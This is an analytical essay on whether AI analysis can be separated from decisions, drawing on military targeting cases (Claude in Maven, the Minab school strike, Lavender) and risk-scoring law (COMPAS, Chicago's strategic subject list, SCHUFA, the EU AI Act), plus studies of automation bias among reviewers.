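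The final step, damage assessment, can also restart the sequence. Comparing photographs of a building before and after an attack is analysis, but according to Klare, the system can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. A company that agreed to support only "battle damage assessment" might find its model helping to choose the next day's targets.

### What Claude did in Iran

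Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude supplied the language-model functions in Maven. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Claude was still part of Maven when the Iran war began, although the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Maven during the war.

The Washington Post described the largest role. Citing two people, it reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The blog skybrian-links reproduces the passage. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian added that Palantir's system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Klare also describes commanders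 using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that does not directly recommend targets. It relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who said Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other models and modules. Much of Maven also existed before Claude was added. But the longer version of the article, Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, calls its own picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also gives Claude a limited role, reporting that it scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets.

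These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Suppose Claude summarised two hundred reports about Iranian radar stations, another program used the summaries to score the stations, and Maven displayed the stations in order of score. The Post's sources could fairly say that Maven and Claude had ranked targets together, and Joshi could fairly say that Claude had not recommended any. If Claude exaggerated a station's importance in one summary, that station would move up the list even though Claude had only done analysis.

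A policy based only on what the model itself produced would permit Claude's part in this example, but one based on the purpose of the whole system would not. Outsiders can't easily determine either for a classified system, and even people with some knowledge of this one describe it differently.

Sankar said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had since replaced Claude without any operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, and said that application developers choose among them. If he is right, a company that refuses to help with targeting controls only what its own model does, since the military can quickly give the same work to another model.

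### What Claude did in Venezuela

Even less is public about Claude's role in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The raid included bombing in Caracas, and Venezuela's defence ministry said that 83 people died.

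Nobody has publicly explained what Claude contributed. The Guardian, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*, noted that the model's abilities range from processing PDFs to piloting drones. Translating a captured letter the week before the operation would be a modest analytical task, while working out which room Maduro would sleep in would be a prediction, and probably the most useful one the soldiers could have had.

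A senior official said that after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this and said that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or industry partners, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic also said that every use of Claude must comply with its usage policies, but this does not show whether the company knew what Claude had done in the raid. If its denial is accurate, it had not asked the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations best placed to know.

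### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The building was once part of a neighbouring military base. Someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but the American target database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times and adds that the military was using seven-year-old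 images.

The military's target vetting procedure, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, might have caught the mistake. Commanders do not have to use it, and it remains unclear whether anyone did for Minab. In July, CNN's sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

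Early speculation blamed Claude, but none of these reports traces the wrong label to a language model. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. Software may still have helped the mistake persist, since Maven reportedly took over the old classification without anyone verifying it, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. In November, O'Connor cited reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had still not released its findings, so it is unclear how much the software, or the staff's trust in it, contributed to the error.

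Labelling a building is about as analytical as a task can be. The analyst who first labelled this one was probably right, since it belonged to the base at the time. The label became wrong when the building became a school. Every later step could then work properly and the strike could still hit the children. The officer could have good military reasons for attacking a naval base, and the missile could hit exactly the place the officer had chosen.

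This is strong evidence against treating analysis as harmless on the grounds that a person will decide later, since that person may have no reason to doubt the label. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the U.S. government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies how the military already works.

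The case is also an argument against banning AI analysis from targeting altogether. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software that compared old images with new ones, or checked each target against public maps, might have flagged what the staff missed. A broad ban on "targeting" software could prohibit those checks along with the ranking of targets.

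A policy could allow a model to recommend removing a place from a target list but not adding one. Anthropic already makes a similar exception for decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. This would also carry some risk, because staff might assume that any place the model had not recommended removing was safe to attack. The policy would have to say that the absence of a recommendation does not count as verification.

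Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the real problem is the Defense Department's conduct, not the presence of AI in the targeting sequence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both are right about who is responsible. But since an AI company can't reform the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, it can only decide whether its model should work from them, and on what conditions.

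### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems in Gaza raise the problem of nomination more directly. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call brought Gospel to wide attention in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024.

Their report on Lavender relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample and found that the system had identified about 90% of the people correctly. Officers then often spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the sample's error rate of about 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Responsible Statecraft, an online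 magazine, says Israeli forces largely ignored this error rate.

The army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army later told The Washington Post that such tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human process more accurate.

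The same software, Lavender, could fall into any of three tiers, depending on whose account we believe. The army describes it as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, which would make it analytical. If it scores how likely someone is to belong to Hamas, it is predictive. If officers treat a high score as permission to attack, as some of those interviewed said they did, the system is in practice making an operational selection.

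The army and the officers could both be accurate, since the army's reply mostly concerns what its rules required, while the officers described what people did under pressure. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts had to approve them quickly. A company that read only the army's procedures would probably have classified Lavender as decision support with human review.

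Gospel's classification is less open to dispute because the army itself has said that it gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, which makes it a tool for target nomination. It is also correct to call it a tool for analysts, but that describes the user more than what the user receives.

### Where the tiers stop working

The tiers stop giving a clear answer at target nomination and ranking. Consider an officer who types three requests into a system like Maven:

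1. List the radar stations that have been active this week.
2. Sort them by how much the enemy's air defence depends on them.
3. Tell me which ones to attack first.

The first request is analytical. The second needs some prediction, because the model must estimate how well the air defence would work without each station. The third is for target nominations. But all three answers could contain the same ten stations, and the second and third could list them in the same order. An officer who knows that the policy forbids the third request could stop after the second and still have the same ranked list.

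How much a nomination matters also depends on how many targets an army can strike. If it can attack only a hundred of ten thousand possible targets, the ranking largely determines which ones it attacks. If it can attack nearly all of them, the ranking hardly matters, but getting onto the list matters a great deal. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so most places on it had probably been attacked, whatever their rank. This does not show that people approved whatever Maven suggested, since they had presumably reviewed the list. But a policy that restricted only the ranking would not have addressed much of the danger.

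A workable line is still possible here if the rule concerns the target list itself. Armies already keep such lists. According to Albergotti, Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets, military lawyers examine it, and staff would have removed the school if they had recognised it. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Adding a building to a target list is a definite event, whereas a summary can become influential without anyone noticing. A use policy could bar models from adding a person, object or place to a target list, proposing one for it, or setting its priority, so nobody would have to decide whether ranking counts as analysis.

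This line would still allow a lot of ordinary military work. A model could translate intercepted messages, forecast demand for spare parts and count vehicles. It could also point out a new playground at a supposed barracks, a sign that civilians may be living there.

An integrator such as Palantir could apply the rule better than an AI company. Anthropic or OpenAI might see only a request to sort forty vehicles, and on a classified network they might not see the request at all. Palantir builds the screens on which staff manage targets, so it could prevent a language model from writing to the target list or answering ranking requests there. The AI company could make these restrictions a condition of supplying the model.

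Statements from defenders of the current systems make the rule easier to justify. Sankar says that AI is not picking the targets, and Joshi describes Claude as coordinating other software without recommending anything. The military would lose little by accepting the rule for language models if they are right, but if the Post's sources are right, it would lose a tool that planners were using every day. In that case, the company would also have a better idea of what it had been supplying.

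An officer could still evade the rule by ranking the radar stations in a separate program and typing the first ten into the target list by hand. To prevent this, the policy would also have to ban rankings meant for choosing targets, so it would again depend on the purpose of the task. A company would catch some of these requests and miss others, but honest customers would at least know what to avoid.

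The rule would also do nothing about a bad label that a person entered years ago. The policy would need a separate condition for that, such as requiring the customer to check the age of the images behind every target before using a model in any later step. That check would have been more likely to save the school in Minab than a ban on ranking.

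## Sorting scores about people: when a prediction counts as the decision

A risk score predicts how likely a person is to commit another crime, get shot or repay a loan, and somebody else then decides what to do about it. Suppliers sometimes argue from this that they are not responsible for the decision. But a number from one to ten is easy to copy into any file, so, like the old label on the school in Minab, it can reach people who have no reason to question it.

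Courts and governments have had to determine when such a prediction counts as part of the decision. Several of their answers are reliance tests, which are based on how heavily the decision-maker relied on the score. These tests work fairly well for a bank that refuses almost everyone below a cut-off, but less well when someone uses a score for a decision its designers never had in mind, as happened in Wisconsin and Chicago.

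### COMPAS at a sentencing hearing

The American company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The program uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. In 2012 Wisconsin chose it for corrections staff across the state, but its scores also went into the reports that judges read before sentencing.

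The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He was rated high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed two consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

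Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had weighed the facts about him. The score also described a group of people with similar records, and he had a right to an individualised sentence. Wisconsin's own corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence.

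The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the score, and that a judge with more information can tailor a sentence better. It was also concerned that judges without such tools often have to rely on intuition. But it barred judges from using the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

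These limits are hard to reconcile with the uses the court allowed, such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose ten people are on their way to prison and a judge diverts the six with low scores. The other four then go to prison partly because their scores were high, even though the judge never used a score to send anyone there. An exception for favourable decisions, like the one in Anthropic's policy, has the same problem whenever the people who don't receive one end up worse off.

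Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said at a later hearing that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. He may well have been right, since the crime was serious and Loomis had a long record. But a judge who has seen the score can't easily know what sentence he would have given without it, and nobody else can check.

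Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to make the test stricter. She noted that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is sensible in principle, but in practice it depends on how judges describe their own reasoning, and a careful judge can meet the test by writing "considered".

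The written warning did not stop the prosecutor or the judge from citing the scores in the decision to rule out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court then treated the warning as evidence that the judge had known the tool's limits, which helped to justify his use of the scores. Labeling a model's output "for analysis only" would probably have a similar effect.

In its announcement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, Northpointe's successor, equivant, said the state could continue using COMPAS to help judges with sentencing decisions. A supplier can therefore design a score for one purpose and later welcome its use for another without changing the software.

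### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago's police began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, a list of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, either as victims or as shooters. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, whose first version predicted only who would be murdered. Its two inputs were the number of times someone had been arrested together with a person who later became a homicide victim, and the number of links one step further away, through a shared acquaintance in the arrest records. The model gave recent links more weight.

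The police reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list. District commanders then had to decide what to do about these people with almost no guidance. Most told their officers to talk to them, either by visiting them at home or during chance encounters. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations that researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, evaluated the pilot. The police were unwilling to choose the listed people at random, so the researchers constructed a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list, and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrests and risk score. The weighted group carried about as much statistical information as an unweighted sample of 273 people. The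 researchers separately examined monthly citywide homicides since 2004.

The list did not measurably protect anyone. Listed people were about as likely to be shot or killed over the following year as people in the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the pilot began, but the researchers found similar drops when they pretended that it had begun several months earlier, so the list probably didn't cause the fall. The list also included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year.

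Three of the 426 people died within the year, a rate of 0.7%, which was 233 times that of the average resident. The model had identified people in real danger, but 423 of them survived. A score can be much better than chance and still be wrong about nearly everyone if someone reads it as a forecast of what will happen to each person.

The list did affect arrests. Saunders and colleagues estimated that people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not. This estimate is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, so the true effect could be quite different. The police's explanation was that they looked at people on the list as possible suspects when there was a shooting. The researchers found little sign that the extra police attention had provoked more shootings, but the records gave the date of the shooting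 for only five of the nine arrests.

If the police's explanation is right, detectives were using a prediction about victims to find suspects. A man could be on the list because two men arrested with him had later been murdered, which is a good reason to warn him. But after the next shooting, the same score might lead detectives to investigate him first.

A reliance test would probably miss this change. Police need evidence to arrest someone, so an officer could truthfully say that the arrest was based on a witness or a gun, even though the list had influenced whom police investigated. The criminologist Michael Tonry, whom Saunders and colleagues cite, argues that predictions are less troubling in policing than in other parts of criminal justice because an impartial judge reviews the case before punishment. That review protects suspects who reach court but does little for people whom detectives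 question and then let go, and no court had reviewed the use of predictions to pick people for extra scrutiny.

The model improved in later versions. The Illinois Institute of Technology reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The programme also grew, and by 2016 more than 280,000 Chicagoans had scores high enough to attract the department's attention, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

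### Why a credit score was a decision

European law has dealt more directly with a supplier's claim that it only provides information. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighed them, calling these trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

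Her complaint eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

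The Court went through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. **The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that banks "draw strongly" on the score and refuse a loan in almost all cases when it is too low.

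The second step matters most for the usual defence that a human decides. The Court applied "solely" to the making of the score, so a bank can't escape the rule merely by having an employee sign each refusal. The employee's judgment matters legally only if it stops the score from playing a "determining role".

The Court also had a practical reason for rejecting SCHUFA's argument. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but Article 22 wouldn't require it to tell her. Dividing the work can similarly leave a loan applicant without an explanation when an AI company supplies a model, an integrator turns it into a rating tool and a lender applies the rating.

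Once a score counts as an automated decision, the law prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Depending on which exception applies, the person may also have a right to human intervention and to contest the result. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these obligations fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

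The Schufa ruling treats scoring a person as a decision only when the recipient relies heavily enough on the score, which is narrower than the title of Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) suggests. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of credit. The reasoning may apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions.

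SCHUFA lost, but its complaint was reasonable. If it sells the same score to two banks, one may treat the score as final while the other uses it only to decide which files to read first. SCHUFA has then made an automated decision about the first bank's customers, but perhaps not about the second's, even though its software did the same thing both times. A supplier can't comply with this rule unless it knows how its customers use its scores. However, SCHUFA could ask the banks, and it profits from scores they find good enough to follow.

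### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose, which is what the provider says the system is for in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. The Act therefore mostly avoids measuring reliance. An annex lists high-risk purposes, including credit scoring and sorting job applications. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

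Article 6(3) then exempts systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
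- perform a task that is only preparatory to an assessment

The exemption for preparatory tasks is probably the closest any major law comes to treating analysis as safer than action. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list indexing, searching and translating files as examples. Translating a loan applicant's bank statements would usually qualify.

However, the exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. A system on the list that does this is always high-risk. Credit scoring is profiling, so SCHUFA's argument would also fail under the AI Act, whatever the banks did with the score. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* said that the profiling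 exception "matters enormously" for hiring and credit systems.

Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a model summarises an applicant's bank statements and points out three missed payments. The summary looks preparatory if the model only extracts the payments. But if it adds that the applicant manages money badly, it evaluates her and has probably profiled her. Anthropic's policy exempts internal analysis of this kind unless it is the final recommendation, whereas under the AI Act the model's comment could be enough to make the whole system high-risk.

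A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption and must document its reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to limit unjustified claims, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they call for a narrow reading of the exemptions. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that a component loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. A lender's supplier therefore can't split its product into a summariser, a calculator and a ranking tool and exempt the first two as preparatory. Freshfields adds that a genuinely separable component may stay outside the rules if it does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

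Under the draft, the law may treat high-risk uses of a general-purpose system as intended if the provider doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. For example, if an AI company banned credit scoring in its use policy but showed a loan officer rating applicants in its sales video, a regulator would be entitled to treat credit scoring as an intended use.

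A customer that repurposes a tool can take on these duties. If a lender buys a tool for sorting documents and starts using it to rate applicants, the lender may become the provider of a high-risk system. This rule would have been useful for COMPAS because it makes the organisation that changes a tool's purpose responsible for testing it again, although somebody still has to notice the change.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law regulates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt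 a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. A bank checking its current obligations should therefore look first at the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists practices banned outright since February 2025, including predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, a limit much like the one in OpenAI's policy. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, so the ban would not clearly have covered it until detectives began using the list to look for suspects.

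### The "principal basis" test in American federal agencies

The United States government applies a reliance test to its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It replaced a March 2024 memorandum that also used the phrase "principal basis" but had separate categories for rights and safety.

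An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. Having a person make the decision doesn't exempt the system, because its output can still be a principal basis for that decision. The phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an agency can't avoid these requirements just by pointing to another important factor.

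The memorandum doesn't specify how much weight an AI output must carry to count as a principal basis for a decision. It partly makes up for this by presuming that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, unless the agency documents why a particular use is not. This usefully shifts the burden to the agency, which has records that outsiders lack. But the memorandum covers only federal agencies and excludes national security systems, so it would not have applied to a Wisconsin judge, Chicago's police or Maven.

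Drafters who borrow the phrase for a use policy should copy the definition into the policy instead of referring to the memorandum, since the White House replaced the previous memorandum after about a year.

### A lender with a cut-off

Suppose a lender buys credit scores and sets a cut-off at 600. It receives 100 applications from people above the cut-off and 100 from people below it. A loan officer signs every decision. The lender approves 97 of the applicants above 600 and 2 of those below.

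The lender's officers departed from the cut-off in 5 of the 200 cases, or 2.5%. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The lender's figures look like strong evidence that its officers relied on the score. But if the score mostly reflects missed payments, an officer who had never seen it might refuse nearly the same people for the same reason.

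The lender could find out in two ways. The cheaper is to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. People who score 598 and 602 are almost equally likely to repay, so officers who judged them independently would treat them much alike. If approvals jump from 5% to 95% between the two groups, the cut-off is determining the decisions.

The other way is to hide the score from officers for a random sample of applications. If they still approve about 97 in 100 applicants above the cut-off and two in 100 below it, showing them the score changes very little. If they approve 80 in 100 above it and 30 in 100 below it, showing them the score leads them to reject at least 28 of every 100 low-scoring applicants whom they would otherwise have approved. This would be better evidence than an officer's memory, though some lenders might not want the financial risk.

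The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said he would have imposed it without the risk score. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the finding that a low SCHUFA score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan, and did not ask whether the bank would have refused this one anyway. A bank that would have refused anyway might therefore pass the Wisconsin test and fail the European one.

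| Test | Conclusion about the lender | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court: the score must not be determinative | Probably acceptable if officers give independent reasons for each refusal | The officers' written reasons |
| Court of Justice of the European Union: the lender must not "draw strongly" on an automated score unless an exception applies | The score is very likely an automated decision | Refusal rates below the cut-off and the lender's actual practice |
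| AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk from December 2027, whatever the approval rates | The system's intended purpose and whether it profiles people |
| US "principal basis" test | Probably high-impact if the lender is a federal agency | Approval rates, the role of other factors and the loan's effect on the applicant |

The first test comes from criminal sentencing and doesn't bind lenders. It is also the easiest to satisfy, since an officer can find an independent reason for refusing almost anyone with a low score. Applying the AI Act requires the least evidence about behaviour. The result would be the same if the lender approved 60 applicants above the cut-off and 40 below, which may be too strict for a bank whose officers use their own judgement.

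A test based on approval rates would also be easy to manipulate. The lender could approve ten more of every 100 low-scoring applicants at random, raising the number accepted from two to 12. The score would look less decisive, but the other 88 would be no better off. The lender could also buy four more scores based on the same missed payments and say that none of the five was the principal basis for its refusals. A regulator would need to treat scores built from the same data as a single score.

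The people affected have the least evidence. An applicant who scores 590 sees only one refusal, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. The lender has all 200 outcomes, and the supplier knows how it produced the score. If the supplier built its product on an AI company's model, that company may have neither the outcomes nor the details of the scoring. A court can order the lender to hand over its records, but an AI company that writes a reliance test into its use policy needs some other way to get them.

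## Testing whether a human reviewer separates analysis from action

A lender can say that a loan officer signed every refusal, and an army can say that an officer approved every strike. The main argument for placing lighter restrictions on analysis is that the human reviewer freely chose to act on it, so the supplier of the analysis did not cause the harm.

### The argument from an intervening choice

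Suppose a model summarises reports about a bridge, and an officer reads the summary and orders an attack. The officer could have asked for more information, picked another target or done nothing. Whoever printed the officer's map also contributed to the attack, but almost nobody would blame them. Common-law courts reason similarly when they hold that another person's free and informed act can break the chain of causation between an earlier contribution and a harm.

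Accountability strengthens the argument, because a court can punish an officer but not a language model. If the supplier, the integrator and the officer share the blame, each may take less care. The officer also usually knows more about the situation, for instance that friendly troops will need the bridge next week. An AI company that second-guessed such decisions would probably make some of them worse.

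Critics reply that a supplier of targeting software differs from a printer of maps. The customer pays for a ranking to avoid doing it by hand, so the supplier can easily foresee that officers will rely on it. Courts are less willing to excuse the first party when the later act was predictable. A company like Palantir that advertises how quickly one person can plan 1,000 strikes can also hardly assume that the planner studies each one at length.

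The software also affects which choices the officer has. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use a standard military model of decision-making with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Decision-support systems build a picture of the situation in the first two stages, then generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action for the third. An officer who freely picks the best of three options may never have considered a fourth, such as waiting until the workers in a factory have gone home.

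The two sides are partly answering different questions. The defenders mostly ask who is to blame, and they may be right that it's the officer. But an officer can be fully responsible for an attack without having had a realistic chance to notice a wrong label. Someone drafting a use policy mainly needs to know whether reviewers stop bad outputs, because an exemption for analysis is only safe if they do. Researchers can measure this, at least roughly.

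### How often people follow wrong advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aeroplane that had some of its features hidden.

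After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a team member described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when given AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less for themselves.

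These percentages are not error rates, since someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly, so few knew much about the subject. Although the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, a company that requires "trained" reviewers should not assume that a half-day course on AI will make them more sceptical.

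A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes more directly. It repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains U.S. Army officers, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

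| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted probability of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same mistake, which was possible only when the AI's advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so the probability of the mistake in those trials is roughly twice the probability across all trials. The figures in the third row also adjust for differences between the groups in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

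Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer. The 45% in the last row, which the researchers describe as rejecting correct advice, therefore almost certainly includes many people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgment.

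These results support the defenders of human review. The cadets rarely gave up their own answer for a wrong one, doing so about half as often as the public. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The groups still differed in how often they switched after the researchers adjusted for this gap in skill, but the researchers could not show that military training caused the difference. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

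Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser is reasonable, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier that advertises its software as thoroughly tested may therefore lead reviewers to treat it less critically, which makes it harder for the supplier to present the reviewers' choices as entirely independent.

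The experiment also required participants to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, an advantage that many real reviewers lack. An officer using Maven may see a yellow box around a possible target before forming any opinion about it. The researchers couldn't test errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. A reviewer who relies on software to flag schools near a target could miss a school that the software didn't flag.

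### How much time reviewers have

On the first day of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets using Maven. A single person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people, the number who used Maven in the Army's exercises, would have about 29 minutes per target if they all worked the full 24 hours, and less than ten minutes if each worked eight.

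The real reviewers may have had more time, since staff could have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. The pace also later slowed to an average of about 340 targets a day. At that rate, twenty people working 24 hours a day would have about 84 minutes for each target.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. Ten minutes may be enough to confirm a radar station in the desert from a recent image, but may be far too little to discover that a building beside a naval base has become a school.

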